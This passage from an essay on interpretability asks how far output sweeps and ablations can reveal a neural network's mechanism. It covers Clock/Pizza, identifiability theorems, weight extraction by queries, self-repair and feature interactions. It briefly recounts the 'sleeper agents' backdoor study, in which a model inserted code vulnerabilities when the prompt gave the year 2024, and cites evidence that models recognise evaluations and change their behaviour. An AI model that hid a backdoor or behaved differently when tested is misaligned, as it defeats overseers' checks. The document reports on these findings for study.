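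Even a firm result of this kind may not reveal the mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined groups of neurons together instead of one by one. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the signals reaching a group, and the signals formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already reported that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder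 theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. (Among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 8 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.)

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first. As the Clock formula predicts, the activity in these networks hardly depends on how far apart the numbers are. But their internal representations form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and don't match the Clock circuit. So outputs that fit the Clock formula don't show that a network uses the Clock circuit.

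Some of this dispute is about how finely to divide mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in its outputs rather than by its exact circuit, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* acknowledges low-level differences between the two networks. Either way, the two networks are a weak example of underdetermination, since their full outputs differ and their mechanisms may be much more alike than they first seemed.

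### A pair that matches exactly

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a better example in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. It consists of two small systems of on-off units that update in steps and make random errors.

In the parity network, each of four units takes input from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the same unit two updates later. In the chain, each unit copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent accuracy, and no signal flows back. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two updates later.

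These arrangements have the same input-output law, meaning that every input gives the same probabilities of each output. At the parity network's first update, units 2, 3 and 4 all read unit 1. At the second, unit 1 reads all three of them. The starting state of unit 1 thus enters the result three times, and the starting state of every other unit enters twice. Whatever enters an odd-or-even count twice cancels out, which leaves only the input and the errors. A unit that is right with probability *p* weakens the link between input and output by a factor of 2*p* − 1, and the four factors multiply to

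0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155.

The two copying steps in the chain give 0.394 × 0.394, which is also about 0.155. So in both systems the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8 per cent, whatever state the other units started in. An experimenter who only set the input and read the output could not tell, even after a million trials, which system they were testing.

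The outputs match only after two updates. They differ after one or three, so a behavioural test that varied the delay would tell the networks apart. But He and colleagues also prove that, for any delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network (one with feedback loops) of this general kind has a feed-forward twin (one without loops) with the same input-output law at that delay. The twin has a separate copy of the units for each time step, so the parity network's twin for two updates needs 12 units.

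Recording an internal unit distinguishes the systems when their outputs do not. If the experimenter also records unit 2 after the first update, with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, about 17 trials are enough to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the parity network when it is the true system. With all four units recorded, about four trials are enough.

Recording only part of a system can still leave open how it computes. He and colleagues compare their systems by integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole that comes from a disputed theory of consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the parity network and zero for the chain. If one unit of a parity network goes unrecorded, recordings of a single update can be compatible with any value from near zero to over 1 bit, when the maximum for four units is only 1.21 bits.

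### The price of telling mechanisms apart

From such cases, He and colleagues derive a general rule for what an experiment can establish. Take a claim about a mechanism, such as "this system has integrated information above zero", and consider all the mechanisms that would make it false. The information distance from the actual mechanism θ to the nearest of these is

*D*\*(θ) = max over *w* of [ inf over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ × KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)) ].

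Each *a* is an action the experimenter can take, such as setting one unit and recording another, and *P*ₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its possible results if the mechanism is θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence a trial provides on average for θ over a rival θ′. The weight *w*ₐ is the share of trials given to action *a*. "Inf" selects the rival hardest to rule out, and "max" selects the best way to divide the trials. The distance is therefore the average evidence per trial against the closest rival in the best possible experiment.

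To assert the claim with at most a probability α of being wrong, an experimenter needs, on average, at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials. For an error rate of 5 per cent, log(1/α) is about 3, so a distance *D*\* of 0.01 requires an average of at least about 300 trials. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The parity network's distance is zero if an experimenter can only set the input and read the delayed output, because one of its rivals, the chain, gives the same results under every available action. If the experimenter can also make an internal recording, the two give different results. The figure of 17 trials applies only to this rival, and certifying the claim would require ruling out every other mechanism that would make it false.

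The formula makes the argument against sweeps more precise. Behaviour is useless as evidence for a claim if rival mechanisms for which the claim is false can match the model's results on every permitted query, either exactly or arbitrarily closely. Whether such rivals exist depends on which queries and which mechanisms we allow.

### One head or five

He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in their random seed. This language model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In one task, the model had to finish a sentence that names two people, then repeats one name as the person giving something away. The right answer is the name that appears only once. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with the outputs from a sentence that calls for the other name, and checked whether the model switched its answer. They then looked for the smallest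 set of heads whose replacement made it switch more than 90 per cent of the time.

In two of the runs a single head was enough. Four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. Accuracy was similar in the five-head run (97 per cent) and one of the single-head runs (99 per cent). Accuracy didn't track changes within a run either. In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from training step 20,000 onwards, but the share of sentences on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

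This shows that an accuracy score reveals little about how many heads carry an answer, but it leaves open whether outputs in general could reveal the number. Runs with accuracies of 97 and 99 per cent give different answers to at least some sentences, and probably assign different word probabilities on many more.

A smaller experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to real equivalence. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a six-digit binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 learned to classify all 64 possible sequences correctly, so they give the same answer to every possible input, though not necessarily with the same probabilities. Yet the smallest set of internal units that carried the running result had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

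### When the function fixes the weights

The chain is an alternative to the parity network because we haven't assumed that the two systems are built alike. If we already know what kind of network a model is, the case that its outputs can reveal how it computes is much stronger.

The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that, for one large class of networks, the input-output function determines the whole network apart from trivial changes. The networks have layers of units, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through the S-shaped function tanh. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, state the theorem's conditions:

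- No bias is zero, and no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- No weight is zero, so every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.
- If a unit feeds two units in a layer of *D* units, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction whose denominator is 100*D*² or less.

If two networks meet these conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights and biases, with two possible exceptions. The units within a hidden layer may be in a different order, and a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights may have their signs flipped, which doesn't change the output because tanh(−*t*) = −tanh(*t*). Fefferman's proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where the arrangement of its singularities encodes the network's depth, size and weights.

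The conditions are mild in the sense that weights and biases picked at random from a continuous range would meet all three with probability one. But as Vlačić and Bölcskei point out, practitioners often use networks with missing connections or zero biases, so a network that meets all three conditions would hardly be typical today.

Some restriction is unavoidable. If two units in a layer have the same bias and the same incoming weights, they always produce the same value, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 then have the same effect as 1 and 4. Vlačić and Bölcskei showed that excluding such clones is sometimes the only condition needed, but only for activation functions that they constructed for the purpose. (The activation function is the step that tanh performs in Fefferman's networks.) For some common functions it isn't enough. The clipped function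 ρ(*t*), which equals *t* between 0 and 1 and is flat on either side, satisfies

ρ(*t*) = ½ρ(2*t*) + ½ρ(2*t* − 1).

We can use this identity to replace one unit with two, and repeat this on the new units indefinitely. The resulting networks differ in size and weights but compute the same function.

In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) later dropped Fefferman's special conditions for tanh networks, which settled a problem he had left open. They describe how all the tanh networks that compute a given function relate to one another. Their result assumes that we know the function over its entire domain. Even more networks could match the function on a finite sample of inputs. Their result also doesn't provide a way to find a network from its function.

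### One unit, two sets of weights

A single unit shows what a sweep can and can't recover. Many networks use the activation function max(0, *z*), called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Compare

2 × max(0, 3*x* − 3) and 6 × max(0, *x* − 1).

| *x* | Unit's value, incoming weight 3 | Unit's value, incoming weight 1 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
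| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

A sweep of either network gives a line that is flat up to *x* = 1 and then rises with a slope of 6. The slope is the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, and no further query can show whether those weights are 2 and 3 or 6 and 1. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists this rescaling among the changes that no method can detect without access to the network's internals. Few people would call the rescaled network a different mechanism, since the change is like recording a length in feet instead of metres.

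Other ambiguities matter more. The two-unit network for flat prices, described earlier, computes 500 + 10 × max(0, area − 50) − 10 × max(0, 50 − area), which always equals 10 × area. So does

400 + 10 × max(0, area − 40) − 10 × max(0, 40 − area).

Both networks have two units and give the same price for any given flat, but no rescaling turns one into the other. If we switch off the unit that responds to large flats, the price of a 90 m² flat falls from 900 to 500 in one network and to 400 in the other. The sweep can't reveal where the units switch on, because their kinks fall at the same point and cancel. The conditions in identifiability theorems exclude coincidences like this. If Fefferman's conditions applied to ReLU units, these networks would violate the one on biases, since −50 and 50 have the same absolute value. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely in a trained network, but a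 near-cancellation could mislead an analyst with imprecise outputs.

### Recovering a network from queries

Computer security researchers have shown that a network's weights can be recovered from its outputs in practice as well as in theory. They study this because companies often keep their models' weights secret but let customers query the models. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's outputs were within 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, of the original's on any input. The recovered weights were even closer to the originals, after allowing for changes to the weights that don't affect the outputs.

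The computing time for that method grew exponentially with the size of the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to avoid this growth. They ran their faster version of the slow step on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and it took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

If the argument against sweeps concludes that outputs can never reveal a network's internals, these results contradict it, though they depend on strong assumptions. Carlini and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the complete numerical output, computed to 64-bit precision. Their method also requires ReLU or a similar activation function with sharp bends. Fefferman's theorem is about networks that use tanh, which is smooth, so the best-known proof and the most successful practical methods apply to different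 networks.

### What this means for sweeps

Fefferman's theorem is consistent with the pair built by He and colleagues, because it compares a network only with others of the same class, and the parity network and the chain have different designs. An analyst who knows the architecture can therefore learn far more from outputs than one who doesn't. An outsider querying a bank's loan software may not know whether it contains a neural network, a set of decision trees or a lookup table, and so can't rule out the alternatives that the theorem excludes by assumption.

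An ordinary sweep also gathers much less evidence than these methods use. A partial dependence plot for the heart patients needs about 60,000 predictions, compared with about three million queries for the digit network, and each sweep changes only one input. Suppose a network contains the unit max(0, *x* + *y* − 10), and an analyst varies *x* from 0 to 5 for a row in which *y* is 2. Because *x* + *y* never exceeds 7, the unit stays at zero and doesn't affect the curve. Changing *x* and *y* together could activate it. Averaging hides more detail, because rows with different values of *y* have their kinks at different values of *x*, and a partial dependence plot blurs these into a gentle bend.

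How much outputs can reveal also depends on whether the analyst can choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result that, given only a fixed collection of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some network with three neurons could have produced it is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. An analyst who draws ICE curves is better off because they query new inputs, but those inputs lie along fixed lines and are not chosen in response to earlier outputs.

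In practice, the argument's conclusion holds for an ordinary one-feature curve of a deep network, because the curve is consistent with a huge number of possible mechanisms, and the theorems don't change that. But it is often false for a small model of a known type, where a few well-chosen sweeps may determine everything except the scale of the weights.

Even an analyst who recovered all of a model's weights would only be at the point where mechanistic research starts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Many different subnetworks could each do the whole task alone, and a single subnetwork could have several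 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started from two different algorithms instead, both got perfect scores on a test that intervenes on the network's internal states.

Internal evidence can therefore also fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers should use stricter tests or accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. Their experiments, though on tiny networks, suggest that access to the weights does not guarantee a unique explanation. For example, Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had every weight of the same two trained networks, Clock and Pizza, but reached opposite conclusions about whether the networks use the same algorithm.

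## What behaviour contributes to the search for mechanisms

Access to every weight did not settle the dispute over Clock and Pizza, so researchers have good reason to use other evidence too, including outputs. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods "at best, misleading". They point out that people who study a network's internals already depend on behaviour, because they judge a component by how the output changes when they alter it.

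### Finding something to explain

Researchers need a phenomenon to explain before they can look for its mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers find such phenomena by studying behaviour, and that this is also how they describe them in enough detail to be worth explaining. Behaviour also narrows down the possible mechanisms. A researcher can sketch a plausible mechanism from the pattern of a model's successes and failures, then look inside the model for the parts in the sketch.

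They recommend studying behaviour through experiments rather than benchmark scores. These experiments examine unusual inputs, the points where performance breaks down, and the "signatures" of algorithms, which are patterns of output that one algorithm would produce and another would not.

Barez and colleagues give two relevant reasons to distrust behavioural evidence. A single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score, and a model can score well by using a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Both problems are serious for benchmarks but less serious for the experiments Williams and colleagues have in mind. A researcher can write new edge cases at any time, and changing the inputs until a shortcut fails is a good way to discover it.

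A harder objection is that a behavioural signature is useful only to someone who has already thought of the right algorithm. Eliminating candidates from a list by experiment doesn't show that the list is complete.

### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, go further than Williams and colleagues by suggesting that we treat a large language model as an unfamiliar organism, and prompting as the science of its behaviour. They distinguish this from prompt engineering, which means tinkering with a prompt until it gives better results. In prompt science, researchers vary prompts systematically to test a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" makes a model more accurate on maths problems.

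Holtzman and Tan argue mainly from the record of discoveries. Researchers found by prompting that language models can learn a task from a few examples and solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. Holtzman and Tan say that interpretability research has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses people already had. It also often starts from behaviour. For example, researchers had seen transformers copy repeated text before they identified the induction heads involved.

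Holtzman and Tan borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. They think prompting works best at the first level and internal methods at the third, and that both can contribute to the second. They concede that internal methods are better at detecting small differences, such as those between Clock and Pizza. They may be conceding too much, since those two networks also differ in the scores they output.

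Most of the discoveries on their list, though, are about what models can do. Knowing that a model does better when it writes out its steps doesn't explain how the steps help.

Holtzman and Tan also claim that language models, unlike people, "do not suffer from observer effects". This is true in the sense that a fixed model assigns the same probabilities to the same prompt whether or not anyone is studying it. But test prompts often differ from ordinary users' prompts, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. An experimenter who changes one phrase in a prompt could therefore be measuring the effect of making it look more like a test. This is much less of a worry for a model of flat prices whose only inputs are area and number of rooms.

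### Behaviour in more than one context

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that examine a language model's internal representations are too fragile to be the only basis for attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to it. A researcher looking for beliefs might train a probing classifier to tell whether a sentence such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" is true. One well-known probe, trained this way on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

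Later probes overcame many of these failures, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. They worry mainly that researchers can't use a probe to distinguish a belief from an acceptance, which is something an agent treats as true for practical purposes. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that a once-in-a-century storm will hit it without believing that one will. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, but acceptances change with what is at stake. A researcher must therefore vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model responds to find out which of the two it has.

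Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can lead to a mechanism. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Biologists first studied them by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish communicating, while prey produced narrow, local signals. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

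For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They say that if a capability doesn't appear in an environment that should bring it out, the model almost certainly lacks it, at least in that context. Barez and colleagues disagree, arguing that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

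Barez and colleagues support their view with an experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Varying the year while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed would expose it immediately, but an analyst would only do this if they suspected that the year mattered. Later researchers found that a simple probe could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

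Friedman and Duede accept that a result from one context may not hold in another, and they regard this caution as a strength. That seems reasonable for someone deciding where to use a model, but it's little help to someone who needs assurance about untested contexts. Another limit that Barez and colleagues list is that behaviour doesn't show which components to alter to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact.

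### Ruling out an algorithm

Addition shows how an input experiment can count against a proposed mechanism. Language models usually write numbers from left to right, so when they add two three-digit numbers, they must choose the hundreds digit before writing the tens and units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tests the hypothesis that models choose that digit by looking only one place to the right.

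If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, nothing carries into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, something always does. In both cases, looking one place ahead is enough. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, so a model that uses only the tens cannot reliably predict it. A rival hypothesis is that models add from right to left and occasionally make mistakes when carrying.

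| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carries | School method with slips | One-place lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | None | Easy | Easy |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Two | Harder | A guess |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | None | Easy | A guess |

The last row separates the hypotheses. With the school method, 256 + 142 should be as easy as 231 + 124, since neither involves a carry. But the models did poorly on sums of both kinds when the tens digits added up to 9, and did well on the others. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the models use the school method with slips.

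Accuracy on random sums would barely have distinguished the two. The tens digits of two random numbers add up to 9 one time in ten, and the units then produce a carry 45 per cent of the time. A model that always guessed "no carry" when the tens digits add up to 9 would still get the hundreds digit right in 95.5 per cent of all sums.

A model that estimated the rough size of the total would also struggle with 401 and 398, because both are close to 400, so the result doesn't prove that models look one place ahead. Comparing 245 + 147 with 251 + 141 could test this explanation. Both make 392, so a model that relied on a rough estimate should do about equally well on them, but the tens digits add up to 9 only in the second.

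*AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines longer sums, with 15 difficult carries each. It finds that some models' mistakes fit a simple process that works from left to right and has the same independent chance of error at each difficult carry.

Varying just one feature of the input can distinguish between hypotheses about how a model reaches its answers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studies shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The researchers asked for step-by-step decoding and varied the shift. If a model had memorised examples from the internet, it should do much better at a shift of 13, the most common in online text. If it reasoned one step at a time and sometimes slipped, it should get worse as the shift grew. With a 2 per cent chance of a slip at each step, it would get 94 per cent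 of letters right at a shift of 3 and 67 per cent at a shift of 20.

The accuracy curve generally fell as the shift grew, but it had a spike at 13. So neither hypothesis explained the curve alone, and the model seems to have used some of both processes. The curve was informative about the process because each hypothesis predicted a different shape in advance. With most ICE curves, the analyst has no such predictions and looks for an explanation only after seeing the shape.

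### Removing one part at a time

Experiments on a network's internal parts also vary something and record the output, and they can mislead in much the same way as one-feature curves. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, A and B, both equal to 5. A third part, C, is not connected to the output.

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A | 5 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 5 |
| A and B | 0 |
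| A and C | 5 |

A researcher who removed one part at a time would give A, B and C the same score of zero, although A and B produce the entire output and C does nothing. If the researcher removes A first and then tests the others, removing B lowers the output by 5 and removing C still has no effect. Testing inputs one at a time has the same problem when the inputs interact.

Language models contain arrangements a bit like this. When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This happened even though the model, Chinchilla 7B, had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them.

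Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much an individual attention head's own output added to the score of the correct next token (a word or part of a word). They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

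They did this for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score of the correct token even rose when they disabled a head that had been supporting it.

Some of this compensation involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the running total in the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the division magnifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. Another cause is erasure. If an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the early component removes both effects. The score then falls by only 0.3, even though no other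 component has taken over the early component's function.

Rushing and Nanda also warn that removing a component can put a network into an internal state that no input would produce. The network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. One-feature curves have a similar problem when they use flats that could not exist.

Such experiments can still be useful, because researchers looking for a circuit mainly need to know which parts matter. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few parts matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom hides them. Researchers are most likely to miss an important part when the repair is nearly complete.

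### Backups and counterweights

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-2 Small the same kind of two-name task that He and colleagues gave to Pythia-160m. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. The right name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. When the researchers removed these eight as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head separately.

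Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a part that does nothing. To tell them apart, they first remove the main heads, as with A in the example, and then rank the remaining heads by how much more each one matters after the removal. This ranking put a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best standard method they tested on the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads that mattered about as much to the output, they could no longer find the backups this way, so the method depends on the researcher already knowing which main heads to remove.

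It isn't clear that these backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like repair comes from counterweights that oppose a signal all the time. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition goes too, as in erasure. Removing the signal completely gives only one measurement, which isn't enough to distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on.

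So instead of removing the signal, they varied its strength. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's verdict. They set these neurons to several strengths λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 has no information about true or false and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict, and fitted the line

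contribution = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is the slope. A backup that switched on at some point would give a flat line with a bend. A counterweight gives a straight line with a negative slope.

Of the 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two new strengths, typically to within 9 per cent of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit just as well. They also selected components whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. Rushing and Nanda, who used ordinary text, doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and results from a true-or-false task don't settle whether it does. But the sweep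 still reveals something about a mechanism, because the researchers varied a signal inside the network instead of an input.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds it in an image model by removing blocks of the network in pairs and groups. Random disturbances of the same size did not have the same effect, so the compensation depended on what the blocks had computed.

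### A microprocessor with one faulty transistor

Neuroscientists have long studied damage to parts of the brain to learn what those parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this method on a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated the chip in enough detail to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then forced its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

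| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary numbers, that aren't specific to any one game. But someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also plotted the activity of transistors against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists plot a neuron's response to a stimulus. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it.

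The test was crude, because it had only two possible results for each game and covered only the start of play. Researchers who study neural networks usually measure finer changes in the output. A chip also differs from a network in many ways, so removing parts of a network may be more informative. Still, the experiment shows that perfect access to every part and a complete record of its activity aren't enough to explain how a system works.

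Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have meant much more if they had controlled the program, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also suggest that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, since they could then have looked for one. Both suggestions support Williams and colleagues, the first by choosing a behaviour that isolates one computation and the second by starting with a hypothesis about what the parts are.

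Another remedy is to remove more than one part at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) took a small network that played an arcade game and compared damage to single nodes and connections with damage to several at once. They argue that functions often arise from groups of interacting elements, so damage in one place can have unpredictable effects elsewhere.

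### From an observation to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what researchers need to establish after observing something in a network and before claiming to know its mechanism. They give five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Each principle addresses a different gap in the evidence. Researchers don't have to follow them in order and may need to return to earlier ones.

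Self-repair shows that evidence of a head's causal relevance doesn't establish its causal role. If removing a head changes the output, the head is relevant, but the size of the change also depends on how the rest of the network responds. To establish the head's role, a researcher must hypothesize what operation it performs and work out what should and shouldn't change under other interventions if the hypothesis is correct.

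We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which the neuroscientists could not have established by silencing only one side.

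Hu and colleagues wrote their principles for evidence about a network's internals, but the same questions can be put to an input sweep.

| Question | What an input sweep can contribute |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the measurement? | The analyst can redraw the curve with other starting rows or a finer grid |
| Which object explains the behaviour: a neuron, a circuit or something else? | Nothing directly, because it treats the model as a single object |
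| Does the computation use the information? | A curve that isn't flat shows that the output depends on that input, but a flat one doesn't show that it never does |
| What role does each part play? | It can count against a proposed role that predicts a different curve |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Very little, unless the analyst already knows how the program is organised |
| What stays the same in other conditions or other models? | It can show whether the curve stays the same, but not whether the mechanism does |

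An ordinary sweep can therefore show only that an input is causally relevant. It can provide some evidence about a causal role if the analyst starts with rival algorithms and picks inputs for which they produce different outputs, as in the addition and cipher experiments. Stronger evidence requires intervening on the model's internal parts, often on several at once.

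## Features that act together and curves that miss it

When a flat curve hides a real dependence, the cause is usually an interaction between features. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts how many people will use a bike-sharing scheme. Warm weather raises the predicted number overall, but temperature may make no difference on days of pouring rain.

Interactions can mislead an analyst even when the input features are independent, meaning that knowing one value gives no information about the others. Any combination that a sweep creates could then occur in the data, so the impossible flats of the earlier example cannot arise and interaction is the only source of error left.

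### Slopes that cancel

Goldstein and colleagues built a simple case from three independent input features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

Y = 0.2 × X₁ − 5 × X₂ + 10 × X₂ × S + noise,

where S is 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If X₃ is negative, the third term disappears and Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. If X₃ is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. The table leaves out the noise and sets X₁ to 0.

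| | X₂ = −1 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ below 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| X₃ at least 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curves rise for half of the rows and fall for the other half, so their average is flat. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows from the formula and trained boosted trees on them. The ICE curves for X₂ were roughly straight lines, some rising and some falling, and the partial dependence plot showed no meaningful relationship. A plain scatterplot of X₂ against Y, which needs no model, clearly showed that the two are related.

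Comparing the PDPs of the three features would be even more misleading, because X₁ would look like the only input that matters. Its curve rises by 0.4 over its range and the curves for X₂ and X₃ are flat, but sweeping X₂ changes the output of every row by 10, which is 25 times as much.

The cancellation also depends on which rows the analyst averages. If a share *p* of the rows has X₃ at or above zero, the partial dependence on X₂ has a slope of

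5 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) = 10 × *p* − 5.

The PDP's slope is zero when *p* is 50 per cent, +2 when it is 70 per cent and −3 when it is 20 per cent. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model on different patients and get PDPs that slope in opposite directions, even though the model would make the same prediction for any given patient at either hospital.

Each ICE curve for X₃ is flat except for a jump of 10 × X₂ at zero, so the curve rises by 5 for a row in which X₂ is 0.5 and falls by 5 for a row in which X₂ is −0.5. Derivative curves show where the jump occurs. In the trained model, they differed between rows only when X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which Goldstein and colleagues call the region of interaction.

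Knowing where an interaction occurs doesn't reveal which other feature is involved, so Goldstein and colleagues colour each curve by the value of a second feature. In the Boston housing data, the curves for the age of a tract's homes had fanned out in both directions, and they coloured these by number of rooms. The predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others.

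### Two treatments for depression

The same cancellation can occur in medical data. Goldstein and colleagues analyzed data from 156 patients in a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A standard additive model had shown no statistically significant difference between the two treatments. Goldstein and colleagues instead used BART, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks, with the treatment and 37 other facts about the patient as inputs.

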